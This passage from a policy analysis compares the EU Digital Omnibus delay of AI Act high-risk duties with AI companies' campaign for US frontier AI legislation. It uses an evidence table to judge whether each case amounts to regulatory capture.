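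An accuser's motive proves no more than the motive of the company accused. Anyone can check Sacks's point about fixed costs without trusting him, by looking at the threshold and the likely cost of compliance. But his claim about what Amodei secretly wants rests on his judgment of a person whose proposals he has reason to oppose.

The same goes for critics who have no company to protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic design the rules alone, but it doesn't show that the rules it proposes are bad.

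### The two cases side by side

The table rates the evidence for each sign and shows how much of the record outsiders can see. "Partial" means they can see some of the relevant records but not enough to settle the question.

| Sign | Digital Omnibus | Evidence and record | Campaign for frontier AI law | Evidence and record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the public interest | Lawmakers delayed high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months | Strong that policy moved, weak that the public lost overall; public | Congress has passed none of the proposals | Strong that federal law has not moved; public |
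| Intent | Companies asked for a two-year pause | Strong; partial | Companies want binding rules, but their motive is disputed | Moderate; partial |
| Action and its effect | Companies lobbied the Commission and governments, but the standards were also late | Strong on action, moderate on effect; partial | Companies published plans and lobbied Congress | Strong on action, none on legal effect; partial |
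| One-sided responsiveness | Industry won the delay but no pause for general-purpose models | Moderate; public | Officials refused the main request | Moderate evidence against; public |
| Revolving doors | Four groups complained about a special envoy | Weak; partial | People with industry ties are on both sides | Weak; partial |
| Drafting provenance | Watchdogs found similar ideas, mostly in the data protection proposal | Weak on the delay; partial, and closed for draft standards | Anthropic wrote a complete draft bill | Strong on authorship; public only because of a leak |
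| Information and shared outlook | The Commission and industry both stressed competitiveness | Weak; partial | Leading officials rejected the companies' arguments | Moderate evidence against; partial |

In the European case, the verdict depends most on how much industry's actions affected the outcome. Companies asked for a delay and got most of it, and their actions probably made the delay more likely or longer. But the standards really were late, and under the Commission's original formula, that could explain between about two-thirds and all of the delay for sensitive uses. The most useful missing records are the standards committee's drafts and the Commission's internal papers from July to November 2025, which might show why the Commission changed its mind.

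The entry on the public interest is almost as important. Postponing the high-risk duties by a year or more will leave some people unprotected against, for instance, a biased hiring system. Enforcing them without standards might have cost companies a lot and protected few people. Without a full impact assessment, there is no official estimate of either effect. The postponement is therefore a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture. If it is capture, it is probably weak, because the duties still take effect eventually and most of the Act remains in place.

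In the American case, Congress has not passed the law, so it cannot yet have been captured into passing it. Drafting provenance matters most for any later verdict, because outsiders can check which clauses of Anthropic's draft Congress adopts. If a law passed with the 10²⁵ threshold, no exemption for small developers and a ban on stricter state rules, Sacks's forecast would look much more accurate. If it exempted small developers and left the states free to go further, the largest companies would have taken on costs that their smaller rivals did not face.
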